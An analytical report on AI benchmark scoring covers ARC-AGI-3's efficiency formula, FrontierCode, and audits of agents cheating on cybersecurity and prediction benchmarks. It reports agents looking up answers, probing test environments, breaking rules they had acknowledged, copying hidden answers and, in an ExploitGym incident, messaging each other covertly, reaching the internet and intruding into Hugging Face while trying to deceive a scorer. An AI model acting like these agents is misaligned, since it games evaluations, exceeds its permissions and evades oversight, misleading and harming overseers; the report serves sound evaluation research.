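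Opus 4.8 had the best results at launch, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that a revised version also gives zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet, such as looking up the solution. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. SWE-2 was third on version 1.1, with 50.0%, but sixth on version 2.0, with 23.9%. The tasks also changed, so the stricter requirements may not be the cause. Still, both versions are Cognition benchmarks of mergeability, and they have different models in every place between third and eighth.

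FrontierCode's score is closer to the true objective than SWE-bench's, but it is still a proxy. A program grades each submitted change using criteria that a maintainer wrote in advance, and no maintainer reads the change itself. Maintainers' judgments can also vary a lot, as METR found when its reviewers rejected a third of the code that their own projects had merged. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, but outsiders cannot easily check that figure because Cognition keeps the tasks private so they stay out of training data.

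### After the merge

A maintainer's approval doesn't guarantee that the code is good either. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same repositories over the same period. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If, hypothetically, 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Agents may have worked on different kinds of problems, which could explain part of the difference.

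*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that agents had written to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of the 28 fixes whose tests were checked, the agent's own tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show whether the fix had worked. FrontierCode looks for this fault by running an agent's tests on the unfixed program.

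## ARC-AGI-3: levels completed and actions used

SWE-bench and FrontierCode grade the code an agent submits, regardless of how many steps the agent took to write it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general intelligence for AI, counts the agent's steps as well as the levels it completes. Its designers think the number of levels completed is, by itself, a poor measure of what they want to know.

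The tasks are small video games, and the player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. In one game, the player has to work out that a symbol must be transformed several times until it matches another object on the map. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones.

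ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. The foundation has published 25, keeps 55 for testing commercial models and reserves 55 for its prize contest. The foundation's real goal is to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, which is how the report defines intelligence.

### The preview contest of 2025

The foundation tested the format in a contest from 18 July to 19 August 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* told entrants to build an agent that "completes the most levels possible", but said that prizes would depend on the agent's score in the hidden games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) explains that the organisers calculated this score by comparing the agent's actions on each completed level with the number a human had needed, combining the results within each game and then averaging the games, rather than by counting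 levels.

They received 12 entries, tested eight on the hidden games and listed these results:

| Entrant | Method | Score | Levels | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Guided random search | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 |
| Blind Squirrel | Guided random search | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Guided random search | 3.64% | 12 | 278,158 |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Guided random search | 2.24% | 11 | 39,881 |
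| Fluxonian | Language model with a small programming language | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 |
| Play Zero Agent | Random moves and a language model | 4.37% | 5 | 7,226 |
| Tomas Engine | Language model, crashed often | 3.70% | 1 | 79 |

StochasticGoose had the highest score and completed the most levels, but among the other agents the two measures were only loosely related. Tomas Engine finished one level and still outscored an agent that finished 12. This is possible because, if all levels count equally, playing one level of a nine-level game at human pace, and nothing else in three games, earns 3.7%. Blind Squirrel took second place although Fluxonian had a higher score, so the published order follows the level count rather than the score, which was supposed to decide the prizes. The organisers had reserved full discretion over the awards.

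The four agents that completed the most levels all searched more or less at random. StochasticGoose used a neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and tried those more often. In one public game it made nearly 350 clicks without any result before it learned which parts of the screen responded. Over the contest it used about 14,000 actions for each level it completed, while many people get through a whole preview game in fewer than 600. ARC Prize concluded that some of the games were too easy to beat by random search, without reasoning. Judged by level count alone, StochasticGoose, with 18 levels, would seem to have understood the games best.

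The efficiency score did not solve the problem, because the same agent won on that too. So the foundation changed the games as well as the scoring. It rejected new levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, but was somewhat more lenient with the first level of each game, which serves as a tutorial. In one preview game, random play solves the first level once in 355 attempts.

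### The rule at launch

ARC-AGI-3 opened in full on 25 March 2026. For each level $l$ that an agent completed, let $h_l$ be the human baseline and $a_l$ the number of actions the agent used. The level score was

$$S_l = \min\left(1,\; \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right),$$

and an unfinished level scored zero. The baseline was the second-best result among ten people playing the game for the first time. The Decoder reports that the foundation left out the best player to exclude freak performances. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason or run other software for as long as it likes between moves.

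The score for a game with $n$ levels is a weighted average in which each level's weight is its number:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}.$$

The overall score is the average over all games. The foundation gives early levels less weight because they are easy and an agent may solve them by luck. It squares the ratio because a plain ratio would give 50% to an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person. With squaring, that agent gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

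To limit costs, the foundation also stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This hardly affects the score, because a level finished at the limit earns only 4%. It can affect the number of completed levels much more, because a level the agent would have finished with six times the human number of actions counts as a failure.

### Ten slow levels or three quick ones

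Suppose a game has ten levels. A slow agent finishes all of them but uses three times the human number of actions on each. A quick agent matches the human count on the first few levels and then gets stuck. The table compares the actual rule with two variations on it:

| Agent | Equal weights | Actual rule | Actual weights, no squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, finishes all ten levels | 11.1% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
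| Quick, finishes three levels | 30.0% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Quick, finishes four levels | 40.0% | 18.2% | 18.2% |

With equal weights, three quick levels would score nearly three times as much as ten slow ones. The actual weights make the two scores almost equal, because the first three levels account for only 6 of the 55 units of weight. A fourth quick level puts the quick agent well ahead. For anyone who wants finished games, that ranking is backwards. The squaring causes the reversal, since a plain ratio would leave the slow agent in front.

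The weights also affect when an agent should explore. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that unguided exploratory actions lower the score quadratically. But taking three times as many actions as the human baseline lowers the score by only 1.6 points on the first of ten levels, compared with 16 on the last. An agent can therefore benefit from using extra moves to learn the rules early, if this saves moves later. The human baseline includes some exploration too, because the people had never seen the game before.

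### The case against the headline number

Critics objected in launch week that nobody could tell from the score how much of the benchmark a model had completed, and the formula shows they were right. In a game with six levels, an agent that matches the human action count on level one, the tutorial, and finishes nothing else scores 4.8%. An agent that finishes all six levels with about 4.6 times the human action count gets the same score.

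This ambiguity did not affect the launch results. An agent that finishes every level within the action limit scores at least 4%, and the best model on the official leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. It was failing to finish nearly all of the games rather than finishing them slowly.

A better objection to the comparison with people is that it used two different measures. ARC Prize (2026) wrote in its launch announcement, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure meant that at least two testers had finished each game, while the AI figure was a squared efficiency. The average tester would have scored far below 100% by the standard applied to the models. ARC Prize later released its records for the 25 public games in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. They list 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) finished the game. In the game bp35, only two of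 14 people finished.

### The case for counting actions

The foundation replies that it set out to measure efficiency. An agent that keeps trying things will eventually finish many levels by chance, and if only completions count, it scores the same as an agent that has understood the game. Counting actions separates the two, at least roughly. The approach has a precedent in robot navigation, where researchers weight a robot's successes by how direct its path was.

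For the foundation's purpose, this is a strong argument, and the preview contest supports it. StochasticGoose completed more levels than the three language-model entrants together, but few people would say it understood the games better than all of them. But if someone needed the games finished and extra moves mattered little, the slow agent with ten levels would be the right choice, and the efficiency score would be misleading.

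Scoring efficiency still requires choices about the details. Squaring determines how much slowness matters, and the ten-level example shows that the ranking can depend on this choice. Leaving out computation is another choice. The technical report acknowledges that data, time, computing power and risk are all resources, and calls it an "opinionated decision" to reduce them to a count of actions. An agent that thinks for an hour before each move can therefore still be scored as perfectly efficient. The foundation partly makes up for this by plotting the cost of each run next to the score.

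The headline could still include the completion count alongside the score. The table from the preview contest shows that publishing both is easy, and ARC Prize promised after that contest to distinguish between games completed, levels completed and score. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a harness for the games, also reports the total number of actions to distinguish between runs with the same score.

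### Three numbers for one result

A result from launch day shows how far apart the measures can be. The AI company Symbolica ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the public games in its own harness, in which a coordinating agent delegates work to others and receives short summaries. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives three figures:

| Measure | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Official score | | 36.08% |
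| Levels completed | 113 of 182 | 62% |
| Games completed | 7 of 25 | 28% |

The level and game counts show that the agent got well into the typical game but usually did not finish it. The score falls between the two counts because it combines how far the agent got with how many moves it needed.

A rough calculation can separate the effects of level weighting and extra moves. If the agent completed a little under half the levels in each of the 18 games it didn't finish, playing the same 113 levels at human pace would have earned about 47%. The low weight of early levels therefore explains about 15 points of the gap between 62% and 36%, and extra moves explain about 11. The estimate would shift somewhat if the agent's progress varied a lot between games, but it suggests that extra moves were not the main reason for the low score.

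The scores for individual games are easier to interpret. In ar25, the agent finished every level and scored 83.28%, so it lost the other nearly 17 points only because it used extra moves. In r11l, it scored 4.76%, which is what an agent gets for completing only the first of six levels at human pace. All ten of the foundation's human testers finished r11l.

Symbolica compares its 36% with about 0.25% for the same model without the harness. This large improvement is weak evidence of how the system would do on unfamiliar games, because the foundation made the public games easier than the hidden ones and Symbolica had already worked with the three from the preview. Nobody verified the result. The foundation keeps all scores on the public games off its official leaderboard, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human games.

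### The changes of spring 2026

ARC Prize revised the rule within weeks of the launch. By then, people and agents had submitted nearly a million score records on the public games, and ARC Prize describes two problems that those records revealed.

One was luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong guess could put the lowest possible action count out of reach, however well they played afterwards. If the second-best tester happened to guess right, everyone who guessed wrong lost points. The foundation therefore replaced the second-best result with the median result among people who completed the level. When their number is even, it uses the slower of the two middle results.

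Suppose five testers finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 36 and 50 actions. The old baseline would be 24 actions and the new one would be 30. An agent that takes 30 actions would score 64% under the old baseline and 100% under the new one.

The new baseline leaves out everyone who failed, so it still doesn't represent a typical tester's performance. On the last level of bp35, it comes from the two of 14 people who got that far.

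The other problem was that a single weak level could spoil an otherwise excellent game. A player might beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one, and still finish below 100%, because no level could earn more than 100% to make up for it. The foundation raised the limit for each level to 115%, so the level score became

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\; \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right).$$

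The technical report prints this formula with the limit inside the square, which would allow 132%, but its text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115% as the maximum. The score for a game also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes four levels out of five gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however fast it was. *Witness* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that borrowed the rule, notes that speed on one level can make up for slowness on another but not for an unsolved level.

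Small savings on most levels can offset a large excess on another. An agent earns the full 115% on a level by using about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline. If it does this on every level of a six-level game except level three, it can use three times the baseline there and still score 100% for the game. If the slow level is level six, which has twice the weight, it can use only about 1.26 times the baseline. ARC Prize writes that a score of 100% means an AI matched or beat the human baseline on every level. That was true under the old rule, but under the new one the agent only has to finish every level and make up for its slow ones.

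The foundation estimates that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. The revisions were sensible and did not change any leading model's standing. The foundation corrected its rule within about a month of the launch, whereas the organisers of CARLA took nine months to act after two teams had described how to exploit its rule.

### From 0.5% to 100%

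Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified official score rose from 0.51% in March to only 7.78% in July, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In their own harness, Schema, a model writes each game's rules as a program and tests the program against what happens in the game. Schema scored 99% on the public games, but they used another model to rerun every game that had scored below 80 and kept the better result.

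In the foundation's tests before the launch, a special harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation feared that such scores would reflect the work of the harness's builders, so its official runs gave every model the same short instructions and no tools. Each model kept only what it had chosen to write down from one move to the next.

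In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI found that this restriction made a large difference. The company let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when it grew too long. With these two settings, Sol finished all six levels of the game cd82, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

By September the foundation was testing models with both its standard harness, which lets a model carry forward its own notes, and what it calls a Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The model used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. On the standard harness, a run at a medium reasoning setting scored only 38.6% and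 cost $48,090, compared with $26,098 for the run at the highest setting, because it needed more moves.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes only the 99.9% score. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The mismatched comparison exaggerated the improvement, which was still huge for two months.

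The first perfect score came in November 2026, from GPT-6.2 Astra, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the latest figures for both setups:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

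Entrants in the prize contest had to run their systems offline, with nine hours on one graphics processor. Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won with 72.56%. It had given up near-random clicking by then, and its June entry used a small open language model that wrote and ran code to study each game.

The standard harness column is the better guide to whether Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra plays better with only its notes, because all models run under the same conditions. The adapter column seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because a person also remembers at move 50 what they were thinking at move 49. The adapter adds nothing specific to these games, so it avoids the foundation's main complaint about special harnesses.

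The critics' objection doesn't apply to a score of 100%, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent has to finish every level of every game to get a perfect score. GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the standard harness shows that it completed at least 70.3% of the levels by weight, but it could have lost the other points by leaving levels unfinished, by using too many actions, or both.

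## Cybersecurity benchmarks: recorded passes and solved challenges

Unlike ARC-AGI-3, which records how many moves an agent needed for each level, a typical cybersecurity benchmark records only whether the agent submitted the right answer. Its tasks come from capture-the-flag contests, in which human hackers attack a deliberately vulnerable program or analyze a file to find a secret string called the flag. An agent passes if it submits the correct flag, regardless of how it got it.

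The true objective is to measure whether the agent can solve the challenge. Companies and governments use the results to judge how dangerous a model might be, and which model to use for security work. The flag is a good proxy if solving the challenge is the only way to get it, as it usually is in a live contest with new challenges. But benchmarks reuse old challenges, and past contestants have often published walkthroughs, sometimes with the flag included. The test environment can also leak the flag. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, once discovered that agents had found a flag in a configuration file it had left accessible to them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches benchmarks for flaws of this kind.

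### Dreadnode's audit

In July 2026 the security company Dreadnode published *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Cybench, a benchmark of 40 such challenges. The researchers ran 22 models from seven companies on 23 challenges of medium difficulty. Each model tried each challenge once under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The models could execute code, search the web and open web pages, and had 30 minutes or 1,000 steps per run.

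The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution or read the flag from the test environment's files. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions, warned that somebody was monitoring the run, and threatened automatic failure.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first read each transcript and judged every action. A simple program then searched the same transcript for suspicious patterns, because the model tended to miss things in long ones. The model reviewed any disagreements between the two, and a person resolved those that remained. Searching for a walkthrough of the particular challenge counted as cheating even if the search found nothing, but reading about a general technique did not. Reading a flag file on the agent's own machine also counted as cheating, because the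 agent was supposed to make the target program reveal its flag.

The 506 baseline runs ended as follows:

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no sign of cheating | 132 | 26.1% |
| Passed, with cheating | 78 | 15.4% |
| Did not pass, with cheating | 89 | 17.6% |
| Did not pass, no sign of cheating | 207 | 40.9% |

The pass rate, which an ordinary benchmark report would give, was 41.5%. Kouremetis and colleagues also give a solve rate, which was 26.1%. Every model cheated at least once except DeepSeek-R1-0528, which passed no challenges.

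The agents in the baseline runs had a search tool and had not been told not to look for solutions, so "cheating" is a harsh word for what they did. Agents searched the web in 161 of the 167 runs with cheating. Looking up a solution makes the score a worse measure of ability, whether or not it breaks a rule. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 began to analyse a program, recognised it as a challenge from a 2023 contest, downloaded the published solutions and submitted the flag it found there. The benchmark recorded a pass, but this is no evidence that the model could have finished the analysis.

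### Did the ranking change?

Dividing a model's passes by its clean solves gives a measure of how far cheating inflated its score. At baseline this was 5 for GPT-5.4, 2.4 for Opus 4.8 and only 1.3 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6. With differences this large, the ranking changed too:

| Model | Passes, baseline | Clean solves, baseline | Clean solves, standard prompt | Clean solves, severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
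| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Opus 4.8 was joint second of the 22 models by passes but eighth by clean solves. GPT-5.4 dropped from joint ninth to joint fifteenth.

Opus 4.8 ranked eighth by baseline solve rate, but under the standard prompt it solved 20 challenges without cheating, more than any other model. Its baseline solve rate was low because it looked up answers to challenges, most of which it could have solved. Similarly, GPT-5.4's "fivefold" inflation compares ten baseline passes with two clean solves, but it solved nine challenges cleanly once the prompt ruled out shortcuts. The baseline solve rate therefore understates what the models could do, even though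 the pass rate overstates what they demonstrated.

The averages give a rough estimate of each effect. Dreadnode discarded one model's runs under the standard prompt because the model gave up on most tasks without trying. The other 21 models passed 42.4% of their baseline runs and solved 26.9% cleanly. Under the standard prompt, they solved 36.0% cleanly. So about six of the roughly 15 percentage points of inflation were passes that the models probably couldn't have earned honestly, and the other nine came from shortcuts on challenges within their ability. Each model had only one try per challenge and prompt, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two identical sets of 23 runs can differ by about four passes by chance. Opus 4.8's rise from 8 to 20 is well beyond that, but many smaller differences in the table are not.

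Kouremetis and colleagues want evaluators to report the solve rate as standard practice. That seems right if the prompt also states the rule. They note that Anthropic reported near-perfect Cybench results for Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark saturated, but reported no audit for cheating. In Dreadnode's tests, Opus 4.6 solved at most 17 of the 23 challenges cleanly, though with a single attempt and a short time limit.

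### What stricter prompts did

| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with attempted cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes with cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Runs with web cheating | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Runs with probing of the test environment | 15 | 29 | 20 |

Adding one paragraph removed most of the cheated passes without reducing clean solves. The severe wording reduced cheating further but did not raise the solve rate again.

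Eight models still had cheated passes under the severe prompt. In seven runs, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Qwen 3.6 Plus, for example, found a walkthrough, noted that it should not read it, worked for another eighty messages without success, and then opened it. Seven models that had never probed the test environment at baseline began to do so. The blog version of *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) counts four models that cheated more under a stricter prompt. The full paper attributes these increases to chance, which is more plausible because most involve only one or two tasks.

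An instruction is therefore worth adding, but cutting off internet access and isolating the test environment would be safer. Prompts can also fail almost completely, as one did with o3 in METR's tests.

### Why earlier audits found so little

Two earlier audits of Cybench had suggested that cheating was rare. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported successful cheating in 0.3% of their logs, as a lower bound. In April 2026, Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. Neither percentage should be set against Dreadnode's 33.0%, which includes failed attempts. With matching denominators, the comparison looks like this:

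| Audit | Cheated passes as a share of all runs | Cheated passes as a share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 0.3% | |
| Stein and colleagues | | 3.4% |
| Dreadnode, baseline | 15.4% | 37.1% |
| Dreadnode, standard prompt | 6.2% | 14.7% |
| Dreadnode, severe prompt | 2.2% | 5.9% |

Dreadnode's baseline figure is 2.4 times as high when calculated as a share of passes instead of all runs. The choice of denominator could explain part of the difference between the two earlier audits, but it leaves Dreadnode's baseline at about 50 times CAISI's figure and 11 times Stein and colleagues' figure.

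Some of the remaining gap exists because Dreadnode counted a pass as cheated whenever the agent had searched for a walkthrough, even if the search was useless.

CAISI and Dreadnode also tested mostly different models. CAISI found only four cases of cheating, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and none by older models such as GPT-4o. Only DeepSeek-R1-0528 appears in both sets of tests, and neither organization caught it cheating at baseline. That fits with newer models cheating more, but it is weak evidence, because the model solved almost nothing in Dreadnode's tests and may have just been bad at finding answers.

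Internet access probably matters a good deal. CAISI's agents could reach the web but had to write commands to fetch pages, whereas Dreadnode supplied a search tool. Nobody has run the same models with and without such a tool to measure its effect, so no one can say how much of the gap comes from tools, models or definitions.

The table suggests that the missing rule was another large factor. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets rules for each of its capture-the-flag tasks, but AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested still attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, with GPT-5.4 the highest. In Dreadnode's tests, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 56.5% of baseline runs, 30.4% with the standard prompt and 8.7% with the severe one, so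 AISI's 14.1% falls between the two prompted rates. Dreadnode's 37.1% is best read as the rate for agents with a search tool and no instructions, not as a correction of the earlier audits.

### An evaluation with unsolvable tasks

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent has to use a specified, known flaw in real software to obtain a flag. According to *ExploitGym* (2026), obtaining the flag is necessary but not sufficient for success, and a second AI agent should check whether the first one used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version scored only whether the agent obtained the flag.

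Many of the tasks had no solution. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* (abstatisticalconsulting) explains that the flaws are real bugs, but that such a bug may not give an attacker enough control to reach the flag. METR's inquiry report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), cites an estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible as set. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a firmer number for a different measure. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22%.

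These figures are hard to reconcile unless some earlier passes were not genuine or the 30% estimate is too high. If at least 30% of the tasks (about 270) were impossible by the intended route, OpenAI's models must have produced correct flags by some other route on at least 70 of them. The two explanations cannot be distinguished from a score based only on the flag.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most were copies of an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models had concluded that some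 tasks might be impossible, and that this appears to have motivated the cheating.

According to Wijk and colleagues, agents could already obtain correct flags by cheating, and stealing answers was not their main aim. Some had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a second check would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for clues about how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but also describes agents that kept going for days because they expected this check. OpenAI had never switched it on, so the scoring rule the agents had inferred was stricter than the real one, and the extra effort did nothing for their scores.

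Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the team relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and the AI readers made mistakes. The broad finding about motive is probably sound, because the scorer comes up so often in the messages.

An internal OpenAI team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

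### When only success earns credit

Suppose a pass earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. An honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and a shortcut produces an accepted flag with probability $c$. The shortcut has the higher expected score when $c > p$. On an unsolvable task $p$ is zero, so a shortcut with even a small chance of success has a higher expected score than honest work or stopping. The severe prompt's threat of automatic failure does not change this, because an honest agent fails anyway.

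Dreadnode's results show a similar pattern on challenges that were solvable but too hard for the models. On the three hardest (failproof, robust-cbc and partial-tenacity), agents recorded 37 passes in 195 runs across all the prompts, and only one was clean. They tried to cheat in most of the baseline runs and about a quarter of those with the severe prompt. On the three challenges with the most clean solves, they tried to cheat in only 3 of 66 baseline runs. In a more extreme case, AISI accidentally made a task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to get into AISI's own evaluation systems that it set off a security alert.

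Unsolvable tasks can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 35 of 100 tasks have no solution. Agent A solves 50 of the other 65 and gives up on the rest, while agent B solves 40 and obtains 15 flags on unsolvable tasks by cheating. B wins 55 to 50, although A solved more challenges. As with the near-impossible tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an agent can earn the last points on the scale by bypassing tasks instead of solving them.

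One remedy is to give an agent some credit, $r$, for correctly reporting that a task has no solution, and nothing for a wrong report. If the agent thinks the task is unsolvable with probability $b$, and would otherwise solve it with probability $p$, reporting beats honest work when

$$b\,r > (1-b)\,p.$$

Suppose solving a task earns 1 point and correctly reporting that it is unsolvable earns $r = 0.2$. An agent that is 90% sure the task is unsolvable, with a 10% chance of solving it otherwise, expects 0.18 points from reporting and 0.01 from carrying on. An agent that is only 20% sure, with a 50% chance of solving it otherwise, expects 0.04 points from reporting and 0.4 from carrying on, so it keeps working. If $b$ is the agent's probability that the task is unsolvable, a shortcut still has a higher expected score than reporting when its chance of success is above $b\,r$, so the credit for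 reporting can't be trivial.

OpenAI now says it is training models with graders that reward them for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. To score reports of broken tasks, a benchmark's organisers would have to know which tasks are unsolvable, but ExploitGym's organisers had only an estimate.

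## Experiments with a visible score and a hidden one

In the cybersecurity tests, researchers had to read transcripts to separate genuine solves from cheated passes. Other researchers build the comparison into the experiment. They give an agent one score to raise and keep a second score for the same task, calculated from data or tests that the agent never sees. (Contests with a public and a private leaderboard use the same arrangement.) An agent that gets better at the task should raise both scores. An agent that exploits the visible score raises only that one, and the gap

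$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

measures how far the visible score overstates the work.

Suppose two programs identify leaves from photographs. One gets 90% of the visible photographs right and 88% of the hidden ones. The other has copied the answers to the visible photographs, so it gets 100% of those right but only 60% of the hidden ones. A two-point gap is normal, because choosing the version with the best visible score favors versions that got lucky on the visible photographs. A 40-point gap needs an explanation, which could be exploitation or careless work that fails on new data. Researchers therefore often inspect the agent's code as well, or have a language model judge it.

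### A user who wants a higher score

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, studied what happens when a user looks only at the visible score and keeps asking for a better one. They began with a yes-or-no prediction task on census data. The agent had 600 examples to learn from and 200 test examples whose answers were in a file it could open. The researchers kept another 200 hidden. After each attempt, the user reported the visible score and asked for an improvement, for up to ten rounds. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had five runs each, and both exploited the answers in every run. Visible accuracy always reached 100%, while accuracy on the hidden examples averaged about 81%.

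The team then built AgentPressureBench from 34 contest datasets on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Thirteen agents each tried every task three times, for 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds each. Chen and colleagues report that the agent used the visible answers as a shortcut at least once in 403 runs, or 30%. (Their conclusion gives 462, but the rates they report for each family of models fit 403.) This happened in all 34 tasks, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only agent that never did it.

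The harm from copying visible answers varied a lot between tasks. On a task to locate handwritten Japanese characters, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the visible answers into its predictions and got a visible score of 1.00 and a hidden score of 0.00. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also copied the answers on a Russian text task, but its hidden score was 0.97, the same as in a run where it worked honestly. The gap between visible and hidden scores was 1.00 in the first case and 0.03 in the second, although both agents had copied the answers, so a small gap is weak evidence that an agent behaved well.

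To test the effect of pressure, Chen and colleagues changed the user's tone in three of the tasks and ran four agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave 12 runs for each tone:

| User's tone | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit | Standing on hidden data (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and polite | 3 of 12 | 19.7 | 0.92 |
| Firm | 7 of 12 | 8.2 | 0.44 |
| Insistent, with many exclamation marks | 9 of 12 | 4.1 | 0.33 |
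| Abusive | 5 of 12 | 12.2 | 0.31 |

The lower count for the abusive user could easily be chance in so few runs. But results on the hidden data got worse with each increase in pressure, so the user who pushed harder got less of what they presumably wanted. The main benchmark used the insistent tone, so its 30% may be too high for a polite user.

Stronger agents exploited more. Across the 13 agents, rank by hidden score had a correlation of 0.77 with the exploitation rate after five rounds and 0.72 after 30. GPT-5.4 exploited in 97% of its runs. But the correlation may partly reflect differences between companies. OpenAI's models exploited in 61% of runs and Anthropic's in 27%, while the Llama models and DeepSeek R1, which are older, rarely did. Weak agents may also fail to think of the shortcut or to carry it out.

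The wording of the instructions made the largest difference. All 12 runs were exploitative under the default prompt, which did not explicitly forbid using the answers. When the researchers added that the answers belonged to a held-out test set, nine runs were still exploitative. In one of them, Opus 4.6 decided it should not train on the answers, then copied them directly into its submission. An explicit ban on using the answers for training, tuning or prediction reduced the number of exploitative runs to one.

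### Shortcuts planted in the data

A ban works best when the designer knows what to forbid. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) hid the shortcut in the data, where an agent had to find it. They invented three kinds of prediction task and gave each a flaw that an agent could exploit to raise the visible score without improving the hidden one.

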